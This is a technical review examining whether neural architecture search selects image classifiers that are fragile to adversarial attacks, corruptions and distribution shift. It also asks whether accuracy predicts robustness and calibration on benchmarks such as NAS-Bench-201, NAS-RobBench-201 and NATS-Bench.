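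Shu and colleagues then kept each cell's operations but rewired its connections at random. The original DARTS cell trained faster and more steadily than its rewired versions, and deeper, narrower versions trained more slowly. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the deeper versions failed to learn.

In the widest version of a simplified cell without nonlinear steps, inner node $i$ computes $W_i x$ directly from the input $x$. In the narrowest version, the nodes form a chain and node $i$ computes $W_i W_{i-1}\cdots W_1 x$, so the other matrices multiply the effect of changing any one of them. If three earlier matrices each have a largest eigenvalue of 2 (they can double the length of a vector), the limit on how fast the gradient can change rises eightfold. The gradient also varies more from one training image to another. Both effects make gradient descent slower and less stable in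 the narrowest cell.

Faster training did not reliably lead to higher final accuracy. When Shu and colleagues made five searched cells as wide and shallow as possible, test error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, but it rose for four on CIFAR-10 and for all five on a 200-class version of ImageNet. There is therefore a fairly good case that early scoring influences which cells a search selects, but these experiments did not include attacks.

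### From a smooth loss to an easy attack

Pang and colleagues compared two searched networks (DARTS and ENAS) with two hand-designed ones (ResNet and DenseNet) to connect fast training to fragility. The searched networks' loss changed more gradually as the weights moved in two random directions. Before training, their gradients also varied less between images, by a factor of more than 100. Pang and colleagues argue that a smooth loss helps an attacker because the gradient keeps pointing in a useful direction from one step of PGD to the next.

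Gradient variance is the weaker part of this argument. It grew in the searched networks during training, but attackers target the finished network. It also measures how gradients differ between images, whereas an attacker with access to the weights computes the exact gradient for one image. Gradient variance may be more relevant to mislabelled training data, since a network that fits any data easily will also fit wrong labels.

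The word "smooth" needs care too. A loss that is smooth in the weights changes gently as training adjusts the network. A loss that is smooth in the input changes gently as someone alters the pixels, which is what matters to an attacker. (SmoothDARTS, the method in *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (2020), smooths the validation loss as the architecture numbers α change, which is different again.)

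Pang and colleagues offer a theorem linking smoothness in the weights to smoothness in the input, but the proof does not work. It assumes a limit on how fast the gradient changes, then uses this as a limit on the gradient's size. But a loss that climbs in a steep straight line has a large gradient that never changes. The proof also bounds the sum of the absolute values in a row of weights by $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. The squares of those weights sum to one, so their absolute values must sum to at least one.

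Their plots of the loss around individual images do look smoother for the searched networks, but these plots also follow random directions. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that the loss of a normally trained ResNet-18 curves strongly in only a few of the 3,072 input directions of a CIFAR-10 image. The gradient an attacker follows points partly along the most curved direction, with an alignment of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Plots along random directions would mostly miss that curvature.

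Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also reach the opposite conclusion about smoothness in the input. Suppose that a network misclassifies an image once its loss has risen by $c$, that the gradient has size $g$, and that the loss has curvature $\nu$ in the gradient's direction. If this is also the direction of greatest curvature, the smallest change that fools the network has size

$$r=\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right)$$

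For the same gradient, a smoother loss makes the network harder to fool. With $g=c=1$, fooling it takes a change of about 1 when the loss has almost no curvature, but only 0.5 when the curvature is 4.

They tested this by penalising the loss's curvature with respect to the input during training. Against a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) likewise treats a flatter loss around the input as a sign of robustness, and AdvRush searches for robust architectures by looking for this flatness.

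The number of attack steps may partly reconcile the two views. At ε = 4/255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' normally trained network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning on attacked images, which made the loss much less curved, it kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. On a smooth loss, a short attack does nearly as much damage as a long one. That could explain why Pang and colleagues saw a gap with their short attacks, but it would not make searched networks more fragile under long attacks.

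The results of Devaguptapu and colleagues fit poorly even with this limited version. If searched networks had a smoother loss in the input, FGSM should lower their accuracy almost as much as PGD does. But DARTS was about 51 points less accurate under PGD than under FGSM, compared with 28 points for ResNet-18. This suggests that the loss of DARTS is more curved, although differences in training could also contribute.

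A flat loss in the weights is also an unreliable sign of robustness. Among adversarially trained networks, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found a correlation of about 0.85 between flatter loss and greater robustness. But Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, argue that flatness protects only against very small changes, and observe that adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

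Even the guarantee for small changes is in doubt. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) showed that the formula of Walter and colleagues omits a term that cancels over the whole training set but not for each image. In a counterexample with three training examples, the loss rose more than 210 times as much as the formula allowed.

### Are skip connections to blame?

Pang and colleagues also argue that searches overuse skip connections. Five of the nine searched cells they list have two to four. The other four have one each, about as many as expected from picking one of nine operations at random for each of a cell's eight connections.

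It is unclear whether early scoring causes this preference. *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) supports the idea by proving that, under certain assumptions, training speed depends more on skip connections than on other operations. But when Shu and colleagues kept the connections of searched cells and replaced the operations at random, training speed hardly changed.

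Longer searches also seem to strengthen the preference for skip connections. DARTS can end up with skip connections on every edge after about 200 epochs of search, according to *Differentiable Architecture Search with Random Features* (2022). *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) argues that the share of skip connections naturally overtakes that of convolutions as the supernet becomes better trained. Overusing skip connections also lowers accuracy. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) found a strong correlation between the share of skip connections and test error in repeated DARTS runs.

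The evidence that skip connections make a network easy to fool is indirect. Pang and colleagues rely on *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), which found that attackers who favour gradients from skip connections produce images that more often fool other networks. That finding doesn't show how well a network with skip connections resists attacks on itself. In Devaguptapu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, DenseNet, which has many skip connections, had the highest PGD accuracy of any network, while VGG-16, which has none, was the weakest of the hand-designed networks.

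Both studies also tested DARTS, P-DARTS and PC-DARTS. If they used the same cells, depth does not predict how the three networks rank in PGD accuracy, since PC-DARTS has the shallowest cell and the highest accuracy. The number of skip connections does predict the ranking, with accuracy falling from PC-DARTS (one) to P-DARTS (two) to DARTS (three). This is weak evidence, however, because there are only three networks and their accuracies all lie between 7% and 10%.

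### Deeper cells and fewer skip connections

Changing the cell and attacking it again is a more direct test. Pang and colleagues built a deeper version of DARTS, a version with 3×3 convolutions in place of the skip connections, and one with both changes. Their targeted PGD attack succeeded at these rates on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Easiest target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% |
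| Deeper cell | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% |

Both changes helped, and depth helped slightly more, but the attack still succeeded most of the time. Training the weights for five steps instead of one between architecture updates is one way to get deeper cells, but it lengthens the search. Deeper cells were also harder to fit to clean data, and all the modified networks lost more accuracy when some training labels were wrong. A backdoor planted in the network with both changes worked 84.2% of the time instead of 99.9%, but planting it lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 2.7 for DARTS.

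This is the best evidence for the early-scoring explanation, because Pang and colleagues deliberately altered the suspected features, but they report only one network of each kind. Replacing a skip connection with a convolution also adds weights, and larger networks within a family often did better under PGD in Devaguptapu and colleagues' tests. The attack was again short, so the changes may only have slowed the attack.

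### The search or the search space?

Devaguptapu and colleagues asked whether the fragility comes from the search or from the search space. They drew random cells from the DARTS space, stacked and trained them in the usual way, and repeated this four times. They also built ensembles of several small networks made from random cells, 20 cells in total, and added a small network to combine their outputs. They attacked each ensemble as a single network.

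| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 97.03% | 7.09% |
| P-DARTS | 97.12% | 9.31% |
| PC-DARTS | 97.05% | 9.84% |
| Random cells | 95.57 ± 0.40% | 14.47 ± 4.70% |
| Ensembles of random cells | 93.77 ± 0.39% | 21.68 ± 0.35% |

Devaguptapu and colleagues concluded that the search space is not the problem and that better search algorithms are needed, but four runs are weak evidence for this. If ±4.70 is the standard deviation across runs, the standard error of the mean is 4.70/√4 = 2.35 points. The random cells then lead DARTS by 3.1 standard errors, just below the 3.2 needed for significance at the 5% level with four runs. They lead PC-DARTS by only 2.0 standard errors. The study also tested only one network from each search method, so the variation in each method's results is unknown.

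The ensemble result is much more stable, but it doesn't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the search space. Combining networks may itself add robustness, and the comparison didn't include an ensemble of searched cells.

Clean accuracy is another possible explanation. The ensembles were about as accurate as ResNet-18 on clean images and nearly as robust under PGD. Across all these networks, PGD accuracy mostly falls as clean accuracy rises. Whatever made the searched networks more accurate, including their training, may have made them easier to fool with a short attack. The ensembles' 21.68% accuracy under PGD would probably fall under a longer attack, since such attacks left other normally trained networks with almost no accuracy.

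Pang and colleagues report high PGD success rates on CIFAR-10 for their ten searched networks as a group. One of the ten, "Random", was drawn at random, and they give no separate figure for it. If the high rates apply to Random too, the fragility may come from the search space or the training recipe rather than from selecting for accuracy.

They note, however, that Random is an exception when the other networks are similarly vulnerable to backdoors and to attacks that reveal which images were in the training set. They take the backdoor result as a sign that the features favoured by search are to blame. The question remains open because one study included only one random network and the other only four.

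### When many designs tie on accuracy

A search for accuracy may select fragile architectures even if it isn't biased towards any particular kind of design. Many of the good designs in NAS-Bench-201 are nearly tied on accuracy, and an objective that measures only accuracy gives no reason to choose the more robust of two tied designs.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, study this problem for trained models in general. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If these models behave differently on other data, arbitrary details of the procedure determine which behaviour the user gets.

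In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on degraded ones.

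The same team found similar variation in calibration and in accuracy across groups. Two models for detecting eye disease had nearly identical calibration on images from familiar cameras but differed clearly on images from a new one. The accuracy of ten models for classifying skin conditions varied more on some skin types than overall, though for most types this could have been sampling noise.

These neural network experiments varied the seed, not the architecture. A closer parallel to architecture search is the same study's test of 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data. Each model used a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. This design choice hardly affected accuracy on British test data, but accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135. *On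 Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) raises the same concern about models for prostate cancer.

If ties were the whole explanation, searched networks would vary widely in robustness but on average would be about as robust as other equally accurate designs from the same space. Early scoring would instead shift their robustness consistently in one direction.

The evidence contains signs of both a consistent bias and scatter. Pang and colleagues' searched networks seem to share a weakness, which suggests a consistent bias, though their similar search spaces could also produce it. Devaguptapu and colleagues' random cells show scatter, because their PGD accuracy varied nearly 12 times as much as their clean accuracy, although some of this variation may come from the random seed.

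Both explanations could be true: early scoring could lower average robustness, while designs tied on accuracy could still vary widely around that average. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train many designs from one search space in the same way, attack them with enough steps, and compare the designs a search picks with others of equal accuracy.

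## How well does accuracy predict robustness across a whole search space?

After adversarial training, clean accuracy predicts robust accuracy almost perfectly, but after standard training it is a poor guide to how well a design withstands a strong attack. Both results come from the same 6,466 designs in NAS-Bench-201, which two groups of researchers measured separately. The results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because a correlation over a whole space depends heavily on weak designs that no reasonable search would return.

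### All 6,466 designs after standard training

Jung and colleagues attacked each NAS-Bench-201 network, after standard training, with FGSM, PGD, AutoPGD and Square, which needs no gradients. They varied the perturbation limit from 0.1/255 to 8/255. The small limits are important because they leave normally trained networks with some accuracy to compare. The team also ran the standard tests on corrupted images.

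Designs of the same size differed a lot in robustness. Jung and colleagues compared 408 designs with equal numbers of parameters, all built with two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. Their mean robust accuracy over the attacks and limits ranged from about 21% to 40%. Size can't explain this spread, so most of it must come from where the cell places its operations. Some may reflect differences in clean accuracy, which robust accuracy can't exceed, and some is probably noise from training. In most of the 20 most robust designs, one convolution follows the other. This fits with Pang and colleagues, who found that deeper cells were somewhat harder to attack.

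Jung and colleagues also used their measurements to replay searches with different objectives. One method was local search, which starts from a design, tries every design that differs from it in one operation, moves to the best of these and repeats until nothing improves. In this space each cell has 24 such neighbours, four alternatives for each of six edges. They ran the search once for clean accuracy and once for accuracy under FGSM at ε = 1/255, and checked the results with PGD at the same limit:

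| Local search maximises | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.65% | 41.17% |
| FGSM accuracy | 93.86% | 48.27% |

The design with 0.8 points lower clean accuracy was 7.1 points more accurate under PGD. (The 94.65% is slightly above the 94.37% that Dong and Yang report for their best design, probably because theirs is an average over training runs.) The search never ran PGD, so at this small perturbation limit, choosing a design for its resistance to a weak attack also improved resistance to a stronger one. FGSM was a much worse guide in the comparison by Devaguptapu and colleagues.

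The "optimum" row in Jung and colleagues' results table gives the highest value in each column. The most accurate design on clean images may not be the one that best withstands PGD, so there may be no single network with all of those scores. Comparing the two searches with each other is therefore a better way to judge how much robustness a search for clean accuracy loses than comparing either with the optimum.

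Robust accuracy also seems harder to predict with little computation. Jung and colleagues used their data to test predictors based on Jacobian and Hessian matrices, which describe how a network's output and loss respond to small changes. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) used the same data to test a wider set of quick scores that don't require full training, such as the number of parameters. No single score correlated very strongly with clean or robust accuracy. A statistical model given all the scores could predict clean accuracy very well from one or a few of them, but for robust accuracy it tended to use all of them and was less precise.

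### The same designs after adversarial training

These results apply to undefended networks. A developer worried about attacks would probably use adversarial training, which could change the ranking of designs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* by adversarially training every design in the space, and they named the resulting dataset NAS-RobBench-201.

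They trained each design for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes, using three random seeds on each dataset and attacking every training batch with seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The roughly 58,000 training runs took about 107,000 GPU hours. They measured accuracy on clean images and under FGSM, 20 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack.

Wu and colleagues rescaled the images before attacking them. The same step may have weakened the attack in the study by Devaguptapu and colleagues, but it is unlikely to have weakened this one. The most robust design kept 48.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for their adversarially trained network under a 20-step attack. An attack only a quarter as strong should have left accuracy much higher.

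They then compared their rankings with those of Jung and colleagues. These are Spearman correlations for CIFAR-10, with both attacks at 8/255:

| First score | Second score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean, standard training | PGD, standard training | 0.322 |
| Clean, standard training | FGSM, standard training | 0.891 |
| Clean, standard training | PGD, adversarial training | 0.970 |
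| PGD, standard training | PGD, adversarial training | 0.382 |

The last two rows matter most for someone choosing a design to train adversarially. Clean accuracy after standard training predicts the outcome of adversarial training very well, and PGD accuracy after standard training predicts it badly. At this limit, choosing designs by clean accuracy would therefore work much better than attacking standard-trained networks and keeping those that stay most accurate.

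If accuracy predicted robustness well, a search could save a lot of computation by scoring its candidates on clean accuracy after standard training and reserving adversarial training for the few best. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps needs seven gradient calculations per batch before the one that updates the weights, so an epoch takes roughly eight times as much computation as in standard training.

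Wu and colleagues replayed searches on their data too, running each method 100 times with 150 designs looked up per run. The averages for CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Search maximises | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | Clean accuracy | 79.6% | 47.8% |
| Local search | PGD accuracy | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Evolution | Clean accuracy | 79.1% | 47.6% |
| Evolution | PGD accuracy | 78.9% | 47.8% |
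| Random search | Clean accuracy | 77.9% | 47.0% |
| Random search | PGD accuracy | 77.1% | 47.1% |

Maximising clean accuracy instead of PGD accuracy lowered robustness by 0.3 points for local search, and by 0.2 and 0.1 points for the other two methods. With clean accuracy as the objective, switching from random to local search raised PGD accuracy by 0.8 points, so the quality of the search mattered more than what it maximised. When the search failed, as with DARTS, the results were far worse, with designs that had 33.2% clean accuracy and 21.3% PGD accuracy.

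The "optimal" row in this paper is the single design with the highest average robust accuracy. It scores 79.4% on clean images and 48.2% under PGD, so a search for clean accuracy can find a design that scores higher on clean images and comes within half a point of it under attack.

Even the 0.3 points may be an overestimate. If the search and the final figures use the same test images, as is usual with lookup tables, a search for PGD accuracy will tend to pick designs that were slightly lucky on those images. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 48%, the standard error is about 0.5 points. Comparisons between networks on the same images are more precise, but a gap of 0.3 points is still too small to matter much in practice.

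### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference between 0.322 and 0.985 probably arises because networks barely differ in robust accuracy after standard training. Under PGD at 8/255, a normally trained network gets almost every image wrong. If one design keeps 0.02% accuracy and another 0.00%, their order is nearly random. Useless designs can even rank higher than useful ones. If a cell has no edges into its last node, the network gives every image the same label, so it gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right, and no attack can lower that.

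The correlation is higher when the attack leaves more accuracy to compare, as it should be if this explanation is right. FGSM uses the same limit but does less damage, and accuracy under it has a correlation of 0.891 with clean accuracy after standard training. The remaining accuracy also differs greatly between the two datasets. Wu and colleagues averaged accuracy under FGSM and PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, and the best design reached about 60% in their data and about 30% in the data of Jung and colleagues. The 30% average includes FGSM, so the figure for PGD alone must be lower.

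Near-zero accuracy can't explain the search results of Jung and colleagues. At 1/255, the chosen networks still had more than 40% accuracy under PGD, and searching for clean accuracy still lost seven points. The training method is a more likely reason. Standard training doesn't penalise a network for being easy to fool, so two designs can fit clean images equally well and differ under attack, much like the models that D'Amour and colleagues studied. Adversarial training includes the attack in the loss, so designs differ mostly in how well they can learn the task at all, which would affect both clean and robust accuracy. This fits the adversarial training results of Pang and colleagues, in which weaker networks such as DrNAS did worse on both clean and attacked images.

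The 0.985 has a problem of its own, which is that NAS-Bench-201 contains many poor designs. Wu and colleagues grouped the designs by how many of their six edges were deleted and took the most robust design from each group:

| Deleted edges | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% |

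The design with four deleted edges is far behind the others on both scores, so any sensible measure would rank it last. A whole search space contains a great many pairs of designs that are this easy to order. But a search has to choose among designs like those in the first two rows, which differ by 0.2 points on clean images and 0.3 under attack.

A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that robust accuracy rises in a straight line with clean accuracy, with the same random scatter everywhere, and that the correlation over the whole space is $r$. In a group of designs whose clean accuracies are only $k$ times as spread out as in the whole space, the correlation falls to

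$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{k^2r^2+1-r^2}}$$

With $r=0.985$ over all designs, a group with a fifth of the full spread would have a correlation of about 0.75, and a group with a tenth would have about 0.50. The formula is meant for ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide for rank correlations, but it shows that the correlation can be near 1 over all designs and only moderate among the best.

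Wu and colleagues plotted the rankings by clean and robust accuracy against each other and found that they agreed well among the weaker designs but less well among the leading ones. They take this as a reason to search for robust accuracy directly. Their own search results weaken the argument, because the leading designs are so similar in robust accuracy that choosing the wrong one lowers it by a few tenths of a point. Some of the reordering must also be noise, since even two measurements of clean accuracy rank the leading designs somewhat differently.

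Jung and colleagues found a much larger loss in robust accuracy from choosing among the leading designs by clean accuracy, because the robust accuracies of those designs were much further apart. Anyone using architecture search needs to know this spread as well as the correlation. If the designs with the highest clean accuracy all have nearly the same robust accuracy, it hardly matters that clean accuracy can't rank them by robustness.

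Accuracy and robustness could also correlate because the search space is small, with designs that differ only in their cells. The ten most robust designs in NAS-RobBench-201 look alike, with 3×3 convolutions on most edges and a skip connection on one. A cell full of 3×3 convolutions is close to the largest the space allows, and Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks did better under adversarial training. Clean and robust accuracy might therefore correlate partly because both increase with network size. Measuring the correlation again among designs of equal size, like the 408 of Jung and colleagues, would test this.

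The ten most robust designs after standard training differ noticeably from these, so a design that resists attacks without adversarial training is not necessarily a good one to train adversarially. Wu and colleagues also say the space is limited by its size and by its lack of vision transformers, the attention-based networks that now compete with convolutional ones.

### Corrupted images

Wu and colleagues also tested their adversarially trained networks on images with the 15 standard corruptions. At the highest severity, accuracy under each of 14 of the 15 corruptions had a Spearman correlation between 0.92 and 0.99 with PGD accuracy at 8/255. Among those 14, the correlation was highest for snow, frost and changes that remove fine detail, such as pixelation and heavy compression, and lowest for fog.

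The exception was reduced contrast, with a correlation of −0.57, so designs that did better under attack tended to do worse on low-contrast images. Wu and colleagues note that their networks could no longer handle fog or low contrast at this severity. Low accuracy alone would normally push a correlation towards zero, so a clearly negative value suggests that something about the more robust designs makes them worse on low-contrast images, though Wu and colleagues don't explain what.

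They conclude that searching for adversarial robustness in this dataset also secures robustness to shifts in the data. That conclusion is too strong, even setting aside the problem of contrast. The correlations cover the whole space, so poor designs can inflate them too, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the most adversarially robust design is also the best on corrupted images. All the networks were also adversarially trained, so the result may not carry over to the normally trained networks that most people use.

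### Searched vision transformers on unfamiliar images

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers and uses attention to combine information between patches. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested 3,000 such designs on ImageNet and on eight datasets that differ from it. Two of these contain corrupted or slightly altered photographs, and others contain sketches, artistic renditions, AI-generated scenes, or photographs selected because they fool classifiers. The score is accuracy on seven of the datasets and, on the eighth, how well the network detects objects from outside its training classes.

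Ho and colleagues drew the designs at random from the three search spaces of AutoFormer, an existing search method, taking 1,000 from each. A design in the middle space has 12 to 14 layers, with three possible lengths for the list of numbers that describes each patch and nine combinations of settings for every layer. That space contains about 77 trillion designs, many of which differ only slightly, compared with 6,466 in NAS-Bench-201.

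Accuracy drops sharply on unfamiliar images. One design from the middle search space, given as an example by Ho and colleagues, correctly classifies 81.5% of ordinary ImageNet images, but 47.8% of the most heavily pixelated images, 33.0% of sketches and 13.6% of photographs chosen to fool classifiers.

The gap between the best and worst of the 1,000 designs was larger on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones in each space:

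| Search space | Range on ordinary images | Average range on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.06 points | 3.81 points |
| Small | 2.25 points | 4.86 points |
| Base | 0.56 points | 2.74 points |

The widest range on any single kind of shift was 11.85 points. On corrupted images, the range generally grew as the corruption became more severe.

Ho and colleagues compare these ranges with the 1.9 points that a leading training method gained under similar conditions, and conclude that architecture can matter at least as much as training. The comparison favours architecture because it sets the gap between the best and worst of 1,000 designs against an improvement over a single reasonable starting point. A range also grows with the number of designs and with random error. Some of the widest ranges, 8 to 10 points, come from the AI-generated scenes, which have only about 4,800 images for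 three kinds of shift. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy is measured on 50,000 images, so its range contains much less chance variation.

Accuracy on ordinary images only weakly predicted accuracy on shifted ones. The correlation was relatively low on seven of the eight datasets and higher on ImageNet-P, where the images are only slightly altered. To imitate what a search would return in the middle space, Ho and colleagues divided the designs into 30 groups by number of parameters and took the most accurate design in each. These designs were generally not the best of their size on shifted images.

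The two benchmarks cover different parts of the quality range, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the one on NAS-RobBench-201. AutoFormer's designs are all variations on a working network, and in the largest space all 1,000 are within 0.56 points of each other in accuracy on ordinary images. A random sample from that space is more like the leading group in NAS-Bench-201 than like NAS-Bench-201 as a whole. When accuracies are this close, even a strong underlying relationship between accuracy and robustness would yield a weak correlation. The low correlations therefore show that accuracy gives little guidance about robustness in a space where nearly every design is good, but not that vision transformers behave differently from convolutional networks.

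The supernets add further uncertainty. Ho and colleagues cut each of the 3,000 designs, with its weights, out of one of three trained supernets instead of training it separately. They cite earlier work in which networks cut out this way did as well as separately trained ones. However, Dong and Yang's supernet tests showed that similar average accuracy doesn't guarantee the same ranking. The shared weights may also make designs behave more alike on unfamiliar images than they would if trained from scratch.

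Specialised predictors did no better on average than network size. Ho and colleagues tested quick scores from seven search methods that avoid training and compared them with simple counts of parameters and arithmetic operations. The parameter count had the highest average Kendall correlation with accuracy on shifted images, 0.36, and the best specialised score reached 0.34. Correlations differed widely between datasets. For the parameter count, the correlation was 0.59 on photographs chosen to fool classifiers and −0.08 on the AI-generated scenes. None of the scores predicted accuracy on the generated scenes. Ho and colleagues attribute this to how distorted and difficult these images are, but the same result would be expected if much of the variation in accuracy there were due to chance.

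The embedding dimension, which is the length of the list of numbers describing each patch, was the best predictor of accuracy on shifted images. In the middle space, most designs with an embedding dimension of 320 fell into a less accurate group, while most with 384 or 448 fell into a more accurate one. When Ho and colleagues held the other features roughly constant, the embedding dimension had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 with accuracy on shifted images. Across the whole benchmark, the correlation was only 0.19 for the number of layers and below 0.10 for the two other features they examined.

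They checked this outside the supernets by training variants of a hand-designed vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes and testing them on artistic renditions. Raising the embedding dimension from 768 to 840 increased accuracy from 41.6% to 48.3%, while adding four layers instead lowered it to 37.8%. A gain of nearly seven points is surprisingly large for a network only 9% wider. The comparison doesn't report accuracy on ordinary images, so the wider network may simply have trained better. The paper also gives exactly the same figure, 48.28%, for a widened network from a different family, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

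A search may be able to do better than this without using any unfamiliar images. In *FlatNAS*, Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2024) searched a large supernet using only ordinary images. They scored each design on its accuracy and on how much its error rose when they added random noise to its weights. They report a good balance between accuracy on ordinary images, accuracy on corrupted ones and network size.

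## Are the most accurate architectures also well calibrated?

Among the good designs in a standard search space, the more accurate ones tend to be better calibrated on CIFAR-10. But the ranking by calibration depends heavily on the dataset, and temperature scaling, a correction that takes less than a second, largely reorders it. Calibration is therefore a weak reason to prefer one architecture to another for images like those in the training set.

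### 117,702 trained networks

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, measured the calibration of every network in NATS-Bench, an enlarged version of NAS-Bench-201 with two search spaces. The topology space is the one from NAS-Bench-201, with 6,466 distinct designs. In the size space, every design uses the cell that did best on CIFAR-100, and designs differ only in width, the number of channels (separate feature grids) that each layer produces. Five layers can each have one of eight widths, from 8 to 64 channels, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 designs. All are distinct, because changing a width always changes the network.

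Dong and colleagues had trained every design separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, a set of ImageNet pictures from 120 classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. Training lasted 200 epochs in the topology space and 90 in the size space. The topology space has 6,466 different designs and the size space has 32,768, for a total of 39,234. Counting each design once per dataset gives 117,702 networks.

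Of the study's 102 measurements, 90 come from ECE and four similar measures, each computed with nine different numbers of bins, before and after temperature scaling. The other 12 include the cross-entropy loss and tests of whether a network's confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Most calibration measures ranked the designs similarly, so ECE is a reasonable summary. The main exception was a version that computes the error separately for each class, using bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. On ImageNet-16-120, it ranked designs in the opposite direction to other widely used measures.

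Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned 11 vision transformers on the same three datasets to check whether their findings held beyond small convolutional networks.

### Accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10

Among topology designs with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher accuracy went with lower ECE. The pattern disappeared when all designs were included. Tao and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration improve together only among good designs, which is evidence against earlier suggestions of a trade-off between them.

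Useless designs may partly explain why the pattern disappears. For instance, a network whose cell has no edges into its last node always gives the same answer, so it gets 10% of the images right. Training should push its confidence towards 10% as well, which brings its ECE close to zero. That would make it one of the best calibrated designs in the space as well as one of the least accurate.

Among the good designs, some of the link between accuracy and calibration probably comes from how ECE is calculated. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Two such networks with an average confidence of 98% and accuracies of 94% and 91% have ECEs of 4% and 7%, so the first counts as better calibrated only because it makes fewer mistakes.

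The networks that Tao and colleagues found by search seem to be uniformly overconfident. They also measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error, which adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy from the lowest confidence to the highest and takes the largest running total. Unlike in ECE, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in this total. For a typical searched network, this error was 4.18% and the ECE was 4.20%, so almost nothing cancelled.

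### Other datasets and other measures

A design's calibration on one dataset is a poor predictor of its calibration on another. The ECE rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were only weakly correlated, although both datasets consist of the same kind of small photographs. The rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-16-120 were uncorrelated across all topology designs and negatively correlated among the 1,000 most accurate. The correlation was somewhat higher between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, the two harder datasets. For the vision transformers, ECE on ImageNet-16-120 was also nearly unrelated to ECE on either CIFAR dataset.

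Tao and colleagues also trained six hand-designed convolutional networks with three different losses, two of which aim to improve calibration. They again found minimal correlation between calibration on CIFAR-10 and calibration on CIFAR-100. A user who wants a well-calibrated network therefore has to measure calibration on their own task.

Tao and colleagues also compared ECE with Jung and colleagues' robustness measurements of the same designs. Among the 1,000 designs most accurate on CIFAR-10, every robustness measure they examined correlated strongly with ECE, including accuracy under PGD and on images degraded by snow or noise. When they widened the group to the top 4,000, most of these correlations disappeared, including those for snow and for ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under PGD still correlated highly with ECE. Robustness could therefore serve as a rough substitute for calibration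 only among the most accurate designs.

### How temperature scaling reorders designs

Temperature scaling divides the network's score $z_k$ for each class $k$ by the same number $T$, the temperature, before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The confidence of the network's answer becomes

$$\hat q=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For an image with scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes, the probabilities are:

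| Temperature | Cat (score 4) | Dog (score 2) | Fox (score 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 (no change) | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

The answer is "cat" at every temperature, so accuracy stays the same. If the network is right only about 63% of the time when it gives scores like these, a temperature of 2 corrects its confidence. The user finds the best temperature by minimising the cross-entropy loss on labelled images that were not used in training. Guo and colleagues report that this takes a fraction of a second.

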